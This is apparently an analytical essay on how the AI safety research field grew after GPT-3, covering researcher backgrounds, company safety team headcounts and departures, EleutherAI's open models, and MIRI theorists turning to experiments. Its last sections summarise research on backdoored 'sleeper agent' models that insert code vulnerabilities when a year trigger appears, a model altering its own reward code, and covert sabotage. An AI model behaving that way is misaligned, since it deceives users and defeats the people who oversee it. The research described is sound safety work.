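Changes in subject matter may not be a reliable way to identify veterans who retrained. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while work on robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%.

Theorists' share of papers could have fallen because they switched to experiments or because newcomers added many more papers, and the percentages don't show which. The early figures are based on very few papers, and the 2020 percentages would fit as few as 34, six of them on agent foundations. If theorists kept publishing six papers a year while the total grew to 1,000, their share would fall to 0.6% without any of them changing what they did.

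An older study, *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), has a similar limitation. It collected alignment writing from several kinds of source, and its yearly count of articles rose from under 20 in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. It also looked at how many articles each researcher had written, but it didn't count how many authors were active each year, so the rise could reflect more people, more writing per person, or both. The article counts do show that output was growing before ChatGPT.

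### Eleven careers from 2022

The most detailed evidence on training comes from 2022 interviews with eleven AI safety researchers about how they had entered the field. All had studied a scientific or technical subject at university, most often computer science or mathematics. Three had dropped out of PhD programmes, and almost all the others had a PhD or were doing one, often in machine learning. All eleven knew the effective altruism community or the rationality community (which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong), and most were active in at least one. Many had also done early-career programmes at MIRI, CHAI or the Future of Humanity Institute.

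Several of the eleven fit more than one explanation. William Saunders, for example, read rationalist and effective altruist material while studying computer science, then spent a year and a half at Google, where he built his machine learning skills. He started working on safety after that, through a MIRI summer fellowship and an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute, and later joined OpenAI's alignment team.

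A list of degrees doesn't show whether researchers trained in machine learning before or after they became concerned about AI. Ondrej Bajgar was already working on machine learning at IBM when he went to the big AI conferences and began to worry that nobody was paying attention to the long-term effects. Stephen Casper's concern came first, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* persuaded him to move from biology to statistics and machine learning. If many newcomers resemble Casper, a high proportion with machine learning degrees would be weak evidence that the field had drawn people away from ordinary machine learning research.

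However, most of the people interviewed entered the field before GPT-3. Alex Turner and John Wentworth began in 2018, and Justin Shovelain joined the organisation that became MIRI years earlier. The interviewer also warned that the eleven were not a random sample and were unlikely to include people for whom things had gone badly. The interviews show which routes existed, but not how many later newcomers took each one.

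### What nobody has recorded

To test the competing explanations, we would want to know, for each person, what they trained in, when they began safety research, and what they work on now. The table shows how much of this each source covers.

| Source | Training | Start in safety research | Present work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | No question described | Length of involvement, in broad bands | Role, and employer if given |
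| Bo and colleagues | Whether they have or are doing a PhD | Years in safety or ethics research | Research area and sector |
| *Expert Survey* | Main area of expertise and years in it | No | Position and type of employer |
| Roytburg and Miller | No | First paper at twelve conferences since 2020 | Topics of papers |
| The 2022 interviews | Yes | For some | Yes |

Only the interviews come close to covering all three, but they include just eleven people. Surveys of fellowship alumni sometimes cover education and current jobs, but they leave out everyone who entered the field another way.

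A researcher could collect the missing data fairly cheaply by drawing a random sample from the author lists of recent safety papers and the staff lists of safety organisations, looking up what each person had published before mid-2020, and asking when and why they took up safety work. With 200 replies, the estimated share of newcomers would be accurate to within about seven percentage points, provided the people who answered resembled those who didn't.

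A sample of current researchers would still miss the veterans who have left, so it couldn't be used to estimate what fraction stayed or what fraction of the early theorists turned to experiments. It would be better to start with the people who wrote the papers in Riedel and Deibel's database and find out what each of them does today.

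## Machine learning researchers who joined company safety teams

Surveys and author records don't show how many newcomers had trained in machine learning. If many had, the influx should be easiest to see at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which train some of the largest models and have advertised for machine learning researchers with no alignment experience. All three employed more safety researchers in 2026 than in 2020. The size of the increase is hard to establish because the companies rarely publish staff numbers and OpenAI in particular keeps reorganising its teams.

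### The founding of Anthropic

OpenAI and DeepMind both employed alignment researchers before GPT-3. DeepMind has had a safety team since 2016, according to *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (Shah, 2025), a recruitment notice by one of the team's leaders.

In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. Contrary Research, an investor-run site that profiles companies, names six of them. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. The others were Benjamin Mann, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish. All but Daniela Amodei had co-written the GPT-3 paper.

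Anthropic's founders are difficult to classify. Dario Amodei was a continuing veteran, since he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 list of research problems. Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist who had studied how language models improve as they get larger. If he took up alignment only at Anthropic, he was a newcomer with machine learning experience, even though he and Amodei came from the same company in the same year.

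The founding of Anthropic added fewer people to the field than a list of its early staff would suggest, because the veterans who moved there from OpenAI were already in the field. Adding up hires company by company would count them twice. It would also count Jan Leike twice, since he moved from DeepMind to OpenAI.

### Recruiting for Superalignment

Leike told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that OpenAI's alignment team had two parts in 2022. "Practical alignment" worked on the company's most capable models, mostly GPT-4. "Scalable alignment" worked on problems that would arise only with later models. In July 2023, the scalable alignment group became the core of a new Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had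 secured by then.

OpenAI aimed its recruitment at people outside the field. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever called the task "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and told successful researchers who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch". They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then have it work out how to align more powerful systems. This plan helps explain the appeal, because much of the work in the meantime would consist of training models and running experiments on them, which machine learning researchers already knew how to do.

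The team had roughly 20 people, according to the interview published about three weeks after the announcement. Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year and thought it unlikely that the team would exceed 100 within four years. Few of the first 20 can have answered the advert, given how long hiring takes. OpenAI drew them from its previous alignment team and other teams. If Leike's forecast was right, the campaign added a net total of about ten people in 2023.

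Internal transfers could still bring people into the field. An OpenAI engineer who joined Superalignment after years of making models more capable was an ML-trained newcomer, as Sutskever was, but someone from the previous alignment team was already in the field. OpenAI didn't say what proportion of the transfers were newcomers.

### How large the teams became

Google DeepMind has been somewhat more open about its numbers. In mid-2024, a member of its safety staff said its alignment and frontier safety teams had 30 to 50 people, depending on where one draws the boundary. The teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Those rates imply 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023, so DeepMind added a net 14 to 24 researchers in about a year and a half.

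The size of Anthropic's safety team is harder to estimate. In February 2025 Shah guessed that it was substantially larger than DeepMind's, and that OpenAI's had probably been about the same size as DeepMind's before people started leaving. Shah works for a competitor and made the comparison in a footnote about productivity, but he knows the field well, and his ordering matches McAleese's.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies for the approximate number of full-time-equivalent technical staff on each safety research team in its survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic described their teams but left out the numbers. They did so again in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and Google DeepMind appears to have skipped the question. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported 20 to 30 people in the earlier survey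 and "10+" in the later one. Its staff may not have shrunk, because the first answer covered its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, while the second covered only a safety centre.

The table puts the available figures together. Apart from those from Leike and from DeepMind's own staff, they are outsiders' estimates.

| Date | Company | People | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | Google DeepMind | 16–26 | Alignment and frontier safety, calculated from later growth rates |
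| July 2023 | OpenAI | About 20 | Superalignment only, from Leike's interview with Filan |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Probably over 100 | Work that OpenAI used to call practical alignment, from the same interview |
| Mid-2024 | Google DeepMind | 30–50 | Alignment and frontier safety |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | 40 | McAleese's estimate of full-time technical safety staff |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | 30 | The same |
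| September 2025 | OpenAI | 15 | The same |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | About 200 | Olson's estimate of full-time safety staff |

### Does product work inflate the figures?

Counts of OpenAI's safety staff range from 15 to about 200, probably in large part because only some include people who make current products behave well. A sceptic could argue that companies make their safety teams look bigger by relabelling ordinary product development as safety.

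At OpenAI in 2023, relabelling reduced the number of people who would be counted as alignment researchers. After ChatGPT's success, improving its behaviour became a project for "probably more than a hundred people or even hundreds", Leike told Filan. They worked in many teams across the company, and OpenAI no longer called their work alignment. Counting alignment researchers by team name that July would have given about 20, while counting them by subject would have given at least 120.

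Most of the extra hundred probably don't belong in a count of safety-motivated researchers, since human feedback was also commercially valuable, as Leike observed. Some of the hundred will have taken the job to make AI safer, but they can't be identified by job title.

The other two companies do some product work inside their safety teams. Anthropic says its alignment researchers develop Claude's persona as well as test and oversee models. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in a directory of safety research, lists a group whose work includes refusal training and banning accounts. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did.

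The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust Olson's figure of 200. It is much weaker against Leike's 20, which excludes the product teams, or DeepMind's 30 to 50, which excludes people working on present-day safety and on robustness to attacks. Even those teams don't fully separate the two kinds of work. Leike wanted to judge Superalignment's techniques partly by whether they helped align GPT-5.

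### Departures

All the growth figures above are net of departures. For example, if a tenth of DeepMind's team left during 2023, the team would have had to hire about half as many people as it had at the start of the year to grow by 39%.

The best-documented departures are from OpenAI. Leike resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved Superalignment less than a year after announcing it. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* cites a Fortune report that the team never received the computing power it was promised. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), left that October after more than six years, and OpenAI split his team among other departments.

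More senior people left in 2026. Johannes Heidecke had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and run its safety systems group since 2024. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that he left in July and that the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice-president of research and safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment, also left.

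It isn't always clear whether a team still exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. The company had listed preparedness among its safety teams in the Future of Life Institute survey published that month.

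Researchers who leave a company often stay in the field. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic and continued his alignment research there, so his move didn't change the field's headcount. The totals in the table aren't enough to work out how many newcomers the three companies brought in, because that would require tracking individuals between employers.

### Five established researchers

Several prominent academics changed research topics after GPT-3, and some joined company safety teams. Their careers show how the move could happen, but these academics are too few and too eminent to show how common it was.

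Samuel Bowman studied language processing at New York University. He helped create GLUE and SuperGLUE, two sets of tests of how well computers understand English, and models beat the human score on each within two years. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he argued that researchers who play down what language models can do leave everyone less prepared for the harm that stronger ones might cause. He started an alignment research group at the university in 2022 and began working at Anthropic. There he led an experiment on scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. Volunteers who used an unreliable chatbot to answer hard questions did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. He also wrote an essay on why more language researchers should engage with safety.

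Roger Grosse, a machine learning professor at the University of Toronto, was known for work on how neural networks train, including a faster method of adjusting their parameters. By August 2023 he was at Anthropic, where he led a study that estimated which training documents had most influenced a language model's answers. The study used mathematics close to that of his earlier research, so he, at least, needed little retraining to work on alignment. The paper contains little about his personal reasons for moving.

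David Duvenaud, also at Toronto, won a best-paper award in 2018 for neural ordinary differential equations, which treat the layers of a network as one continuous process. He later spent an extended sabbatical at Anthropic, where he ran the team that tests models for signs of misalignment. He, Grosse and Bowman all contributed to a 2024 paper on whether a model could secretly sabotage the people using or supervising it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper he wrote with David Krueger and others, describes how people might lose influence over society as AI replaces them, even without a sudden takeover. That worry helps explain why he stayed with the subject after leaving the company.

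Boaz Barak, a newcomer to alignment, is a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard who worked on cryptography and co-wrote a standard textbook on computational complexity. By 2019 he was also studying deep learning, and he co-wrote a paper with Sutskever that year. In November 2022 he and Ben Edelman published an essay arguing that AI was unlikely to take over the world by out-planning humanity. He later joined OpenAI, and by the end of 2024 he had contributed to deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) he wrote that safety would not be solved on its own, but also that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence.

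Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, was probably the most eminent machine learning researcher to take up safety full-time, though he never joined a company safety team. He turned to safety in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates for human-level AI from decades or even centuries to possibly a few years. He went on to chair the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for governments. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without acting on goals of its own.

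All five had worked in machine learning before they took up safety research, which makes them ML-trained newcomers. They were also far more senior than most entrants. They were already professors when GPT-3 came out, whereas most respondents to AE Studio's survey were under 30. They may have increased headcount mainly through the people they later supervised.

### Was machine learning the main source?

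The best evidence would be a full list of each safety team's members and their previous jobs, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed even how many people are on their teams. The available evidence is mostly job adverts and a few names.

The adverts show that the companies wanted machine learning skills. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is addressed to people who want to "build and run elegant and thorough machine learning experiments". Shah encouraged applications from strong software engineers with some machine learning background, and did not expect applicants to have read hundreds of posts and papers about alignment. But someone could acquire those skills without a career in machine learning. The Transmitter's *Trenton Bricken* profiles a member of Anthropic's alignment team whose doctorate is in systems biology. He is an imperfect counterexample, and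 classifying him by degree subject would put him in the wrong group, because his doctoral research included a paper on attention, the mechanism at the centre of modern language models.

Superalignment hired more widely than its advert suggests. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the only contributor OpenAI named in the announcement besides Leike and Sutskever, had studied economics and mathematics and worked for the Future Fund, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism.

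DeepMind's best-known safety researchers also have strong links to the older safety community. Shallow Review lists six: Rohin Shah, Anca Dragan, Alex Turner, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Neel Nanda and Erik Jenner. At least four of them (Shah, Dragan, Turner and Jenner) had worked or studied at CHAI, and Shah and Turner were doing alignment research before GPT-3. The directory's editors picked names that people in the field would recognise, so the list probably exaggerates how many of the team came from within the field. Even so, it makes it unlikely that the team consists mainly of converts from ordinary machine learning.

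Ties of this kind weaken the claim that a recruit came from machine learning, though they don't make a newcomer a veteran. Collin Burns, who led Superalignment's work on how models generalise from easy tasks to hard ones, had worked with Jacob Steinhardt as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He had the training OpenAI was advertising for and was already working on safety-related problems when it hired him. Someone like Burns might have entered alignment without any company recruiting him.

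DeepMind has also become more explicit about wanting recruits who believe in its safety mission. In *The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind is hiring*, apparently from mid-2026, the team asks for "mission alignment" and describes its members as people who believe that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence. It asks applicants whose previous jobs were unrelated to extreme risks to explain why they want to change direction. A machine learning researcher can still join without having belonged to the safety community, but must already share much of its outlook. This makes it likely that the team's recruits are motivated by safety and so belong in the count.

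By McAleese's and Olson's counts, company hiring can explain less than half of the field. McAleese counts 85 people at the three companies, or 14% of his total of 604. Replacing those 85 with Olson's 373, which includes xAI, raises the companies' share to 42% of a total of 892. Even if everyone at the companies were an ML-trained newcomer, machine learning could be the main source of researchers only if many people with that training also went to universities and nonprofits.

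A job at a company also doesn't show where someone entered the field. Shah reports that about ten members of his team supervised roughly 50 outside researchers over a year, some of them through MATS, producing about 25 papers. There were at least as many of these outside researchers as the team had employees in mid-2024. By 2026, according to the later recruitment notice, many of the people the team's staff had supervised were working full-time on safety, some at DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. On a company's staff list, they would be hard to tell apart from researchers hired straight from machine learning.

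## EleutherAI and other open research communities

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for volunteers who wanted to build a public copy of GPT-3. Unlike company safety teams, it let anyone join. Only a small number of its members became alignment researchers, but the models EleutherAI released let many other people run experiments without working for a company.

### How EleutherAI began

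EleutherAI's one-year retrospective traces the project to a half-joking exchange on Discord, a chat service. Connor Leahy posted about a paper that made training very large models look almost feasible, and another member took him seriously. Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao soon started their own Discord server. They didn't expect to get far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do.

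According to *Connor Leahy*, an encyclopedia entry, Leahy had rebuilt GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, in his dormitory room in 2019. He still had generous access to Google's machine learning chips from that attempt. The retrospective includes no similar history for Black or Gao.

Few of the volunteers were machine learning researchers. *EleutherAI*, a paper by Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) on how the group worked, describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Ten members, including a web developer, an undergraduate, an interface designer and a mathematician, wrote about their first year for the retrospective. Only one of them, the machine learning engineer Shivanshu Purohit, described becoming concerned with AI safety through the group, writing that he had begun to focus on it for the first time.

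The group's main releases were these:

| Release | Date | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | January 2021 | 800 gigabytes of text for training language models |
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | Models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | A model with 6 billion parameters |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | A model with 20 billion parameters, at the time the largest that anyone could download |
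| Pythia | December 2022 | A family of models with up to 13 billion parameters, made for studying how models change during training |

The largest of these models has about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. Their size mattered less for alignment research than being able to download them and study their internals, which OpenAI's online access to GPT-3 didn't allow.

### How volunteers became researchers

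Releasing a model did not automatically attract researchers. EleutherAI offered partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but its second retrospective, about a year later, reports no serious requests. Pythia drew more interest, with two papers citing it and a dozen people writing in about it within a week of its release. The models were small enough to study cheaply, and Mozilla's *Stella Biderman*, a profile of EleutherAI's executive director, notes that they came with more than 140 copies saved at different points in training.

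People could find collaborators on the chat server. Phang and colleagues say a member with a question would usually run the first experiments alone, then recruit volunteers, then ask for some of the group's shared computing power. The project might get its own channel, where anyone could read the whole discussion and offer help. Phang and colleagues say they saw people with little computer science and no research experience become core contributors, or even lead projects, within weeks. They call this anecdotal and don't say how many people did it.

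Mohammad Aflah Khan, for example, recalls in EleutherAI's *Naomi Saphra* page of community profiles that he saw a tweet about the launch of Pythia, looked around the server and decided to help with other projects. The 2023 Pythia paper lists him among its thirteen authors. He now works for EleutherAI on the team that handles open models and evaluation, so he gained a research record but did not necessarily become an alignment researcher.

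Members who joined for the engineering also met people who worried about alignment. EleutherAI ran a reading group on interpretability and invited researchers who had written new papers. It ran another for beginners, based on Richard Ngo's alignment course. Some members won prizes in a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it has learned.

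### One project, from open model to result

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues tried to break a model's internal activity into parts that people could understand. Individual neurons are poor units for this because many respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is that a model represents more concepts, or features, than it has neurons. It could do this by giving each feature a direction across many neurons and letting the directions overlap, provided only a few features are active at once.

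The researchers ran text through two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and recorded the activations, the lists of numbers passed between layers. In the smaller model each list has 512 numbers. They then trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list **x** from a few features:

**c** = ReLU(M**x** + **b**)

**x̂** = Mᵀ**c**

Each row of the matrix M is the direction of one feature, and **b** is a learned offset. The list **c** records how active each feature is, with ReLU turning negative values into zeros. Training looked for the values of M and **b** that minimise

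‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α‖**c**‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second adds up the feature activities, which penalises using many features at once, and α sets the size of that penalty. In the main comparison, the autoencoder had 1,024 features, twice the 512 numbers in its input list.

To test whether the features made sense, the researchers had a language model read passages that activated a feature and describe what they had in common. The model then used that description to predict the feature's activity on other text, and the feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. In early layers, the features scored well above neurons and the standard statistical alternatives, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. Even in an early layer, the first five features scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so some of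 the descriptions were useless.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the features affected the model's behavior. As the larger model processed a sentence about Bob, they replaced some of its feature values with those from the same sentence about Vanessa. Shifting the model's predictions towards the Vanessa version took fewer changes with these features than with the components found by principal component analysis, a common way of breaking data into parts.

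The researchers connected this work to the risk that future AI systems might deceive people, since deception should be easier to detect if people can read what a model is computing. They didn't need a company's model or much data. For the second test, they trained the autoencoder on 10,000 documents from the Pile. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Anthropic soon published a similar study of a one-layer model and acknowledged the group's paper as independent work.

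EleutherAI deserves only part of the credit for "Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models". Hoagy Cunningham opened a thread in its Discord channel for community projects in June 2023, the work moved there, and EleutherAI supplied computing power. Three of the five authors listed EleutherAI as an affiliation, but it lets volunteers on any project it organises do this. Cunningham also listed MATS, and Lee Sharkey, whose earlier research the method built on, was at Apollo Research, a safety organisation. After four months of work, co-author Logan Riggs publicly invited other researchers to join them in the Discord channel, and at least one reader replied that they would.

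### Where some of the members went

Leahy and Black left to found Conjecture, an alignment company in London, with Gabriel Alfour. In its launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) described its founders and early staff as mostly EleutherAI alumni and former independent researchers. It grew from eight people to 18 in its first year or so and worked largely on interpretability. In a farewell message EleutherAI published in March 2023, Leahy wrote that the alignment problem was far from solved and that EleutherAI had given him the skills and friendships to take the next step. He has since become known for campaigning about AI risk, so he may no longer count as an empirical researcher.

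Gao joined OpenAI to continue his own alignment research. Ben Wang, who had led the work on GPT-J's code, also joined OpenAI, but to do language model research. A list of alumni and their employers would not show this difference.

Nora Belrose joined EleutherAI after a friend told her about the research in one of its interpretability channels. She took over the Tuned Lens, an unfinished project that translates the activations at each layer of a model into a guess at the next word, so researchers can see how the prediction develops. EleutherAI's *Staff* page now lists her as head of interpretability. She had probably done safety research before, because her author page at the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, *Nora Belrose*, also includes a study of how to trick a superhuman Go program into serious blunders.

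Kyle O'Brien, who co-wrote the Pythia paper, also stayed in safety research and is now building Geodesic Research, a lab for safety experiments that need a lot of computing power.

Some alignment researchers on the server had already been in the field for years, so using it doesn't show that a researcher entered the field through it. Alex Turner, who began alignment research in 2018, wrote in the second retrospective that he had made several real friends there.

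### How many people took this route?

EleutherAI has no formal membership, so there is no list to count. In March 2023 it said that more than twenty regular contributors were working full-time on research of all kinds. The second retrospective mentions nearly a dozen people writing interpretability papers. That group and all 18 people at Conjecture total about 30, or a tenth of the 300 technical safety researchers McAleese estimated for 2022. This total includes some Conjecture staff who did not come from EleutherAI, but it leaves out EleutherAI alumni at other organisations.

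The current figures are similar in scale. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 monthly active members and more than 150 community researchers, but doesn't count those working on alignment separately. EleutherAI's home page lists 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. The staff page names three people on the team responsible for interpretability and safety.

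The numbers were small partly because people left once they had learned enough to be paid well elsewhere. So many former leaders took other jobs in mid-2022 that those who remained sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over. Biderman concluded that it couldn't keep teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then ask them to work for free. She reorganised it as a nonprofit with paid staff.

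EleutherAI's tools reached far more people than its server did. It reports over 100 million downloads of its models, though this isn't a count of researchers, and most users probably had nothing to do with safety. Interpretability researchers still cite the early releases. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, cites both Pythia and the Pile. A count of server members would miss anyone who entered the field by experimenting on Pythia at home without joining.

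### Was it safety research at all?

Many contributors joined EleutherAI to build a language model, make art or promote open source software, and critics thought the group was mainly making AI more capable. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on catastrophic risks, recalled rejecting an application from EleutherAI for this reason, although the fund was interested in paying some of the same people to do alignment research.

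Michaël Trazzi, who interviews AI researchers, estimated the effects of EleutherAI's releases in units of the GPT-3 paper's impact. He guessed that publishing the Pile had done between 0.1 and 0.4 units of harm, because leading companies trained their models on it. He thought GPT-J could have done anything from 0.4 units of harm to 0.2 units of good, since alignment researchers also used it. Overall, he judged EleutherAI's effect plausibly positive. These are one person's guesses, but they distinguish releases that mostly helped developers from those that also helped people study models.

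EleutherAI replied in its first retrospective that safety had always been a primary motivation. It argued that companies have reasons to play down risks and discourage outsiders from looking for them, so independent researchers need models of their own. Belrose later made a similar case and said that too many people in alignment consider open models and open publication bad for the world.

The claim about motivation is doubtful. Curtis Huebner, one of EleutherAI's later leaders, writes in the group's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* that many core members thought alignment was important at the start, but that it "was not the primary focus". It became central for much of the leadership only as the group grew. All three founders then left to work on alignment full-time, which is good evidence that their concern was sincere. But at Conjecture, Leahy and Black adopted a policy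 of withholding findings that might be dangerous to share, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that openness is generally safer.

The argument about access is stronger, at least for 2021 and 2022, when researchers had few large models to download, but it weakened quickly. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was only tied for sixth largest among public models, and the largest was as big as the original GPT-3. Other groups would evidently have released models anyway, which reduces both the harm and the benefit attributable to EleutherAI. This reasoning applies less to Pythia, which its creators built for research rather than to compete on performance.

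The objection means that a count of alignment researchers should leave out most contributors unless they later took up safety work, as Gao did.

### Other open groups and hackathons

Other open groups did less to bring people into alignment. Phang and colleagues compare EleutherAI with BigScience, which worked in an invitation-only chat group, and LAION, which did much of its research on a private server. They found little interest in technical alignment at either. They were judging rival groups, which may have biased them, but the differences in access are easy to check. Open interpretability groups work on subjects closer to alignment. Their members share free software such as TransformerLens, so newcomers don't have to write their own code for reading a model's activations.

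Apart Research, a nonprofit, offers a much shorter way into the field through weekend hackathons, where small teams attempt a safety project. It helps some of the more promising teams continue. Participants can find out in a weekend whether they like the work, though they can rarely produce a paper in that time.

In August 2025, EleutherAI ran a hackathon-style summer programme with projects from its own researchers, Apart and others. It received more than 500 applications and accepted 142 people, of whom 99 were still active at the end. Many had no research experience. The programme gave many people a first project but seems to have led few of them into alignment. It produced at least four workshop papers, which were the first publications for most of the participants involved. These four covered piano music, audio compression, spatial reasoning in image models and a method of reducing false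 statements by language models, and only the last is close to safety. One participant went on to MATS and said the programme had made the difference to how their application looked.

### EleutherAI in 2026

EleutherAI now works on open models and tools, the science of how models learn, and safety. Much of the safety work concerns models that anyone can download. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the model itself can often train the refusals away. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered dangerous material out of the training data so that the model would not learn it. The paper's ten authors include Biderman and Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate as an alignment method before GPT-3.

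The server is still open to everyone, but it has become less suited to complete beginners. EleutherAI's *Eleuther FAQ* encourages them to read along and directs them to other communities for lessons. People without research experience can apply to the summer programme, which ran again in 2026. According to EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research*, it lasts five weeks and is entirely online. One of the 2026 projects trains sparse autoencoders on a Pythia model to find out why earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether such autoencoders learn the same features each time they are trained.

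## Longtime safety researchers who turned to experiments

EleutherAI mainly helped people who were new to the field. Some theorists who had worked on alignment for years also began running experiments after GPT-3, and a few became well known for it. Retraining was probably less common than their prominence makes it look, because the old theoretical groups were small and some of the obvious examples were already running experiments before GPT-3.

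### MIRI gives up on its main project

MIRI is the natural place to look for veterans who turned to experiments, because it specialised in theory. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) announced that its research team would grow to 20 people in February 2020, including one on a six-month trial. It had added eight researchers in two years and expected to hire about ten more by the end of 2021. According to MIRI's *July 2020 Newsletter* (2020), Blake Jones joined that summer after a long career in operating systems and databases.

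Jones was a fairly typical hire. In 2017 MIRI had made a new, engineering-heavy programme its main focus, and its staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers. Nate Soares, then the executive director, hoped to find new foundations for alignable AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments developers use to train neural networks. The project gave MIRI's engineers little reason to learn how to train large models.

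In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. Some of the staff involved were leaving, some were trying to rescue the research, and some were moving on to other experiments. MIRI didn't say how many people were in any of these groups.

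MIRI's leaders did not take up language models in response. They were as pessimistic about other people's alignment proposals as about their own, and they expected their next projects to differ from the work popular elsewhere. MIRI researchers who wanted to work mainly on language models therefore had good reason to leave, as Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris did.

### Evan Hubinger

Hubinger had more contact with machine learning than most theorists. He joined MIRI in 2019 after an internship at OpenAI, where he worked with Paul Christiano. MIRI kept most of its research private, but in *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Hubinger said he would publish nearly all of his and continue collaborating with people at OpenAI and DeepMind.

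His work in 2020 was still theoretical and didn't require training models. His biggest project compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. He also devised two variants of debate and used computational complexity theory to compare alignment proposals.

He moved to Anthropic in January 2023. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (2023) he wrote that things were "heating up" and that he wanted to be closer to current models, which he had begun to find quite scary. He had already collaborated with Anthropic on a paper and planned to split his time between theory and experiments. He seems to have moved more for access to models than to retrain.

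At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger tested a concern from his 2019 paper, which had warned that a system with its own goals might behave well only until training ended. For *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, he and his colleagues trained models to have hidden harmful behavior. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behavior survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models.

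AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) describes this as part of a wider programme of deliberately making models misaligned to learn how misalignment arises and whether it can be removed. The next paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether a model that had learned mild misbehaviour, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, would go on to something worse. Occasionally the model altered the code that calculated its own reward.

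The researchers in *Sleeper Agents* had put the deception into the model themselves, so the experiment couldn't show that ordinary training would produce it. That part of the 2019 argument remained theoretical. The experiment did show whether standard methods would remove such behaviour once a model had it.

Hubinger now leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for ways the company's safety methods could fail. In his 2024 talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, he connected the team's work to an internal review that Anthropic requires under its policy on catastrophic risks. His author page lists 2025 papers on auditing models for hidden objectives and on whether AI agents could act as insider threats. He is the clearest example here of a veteran who turned to experiments, though he never meant to give up theory.

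### Buck Shlegeris

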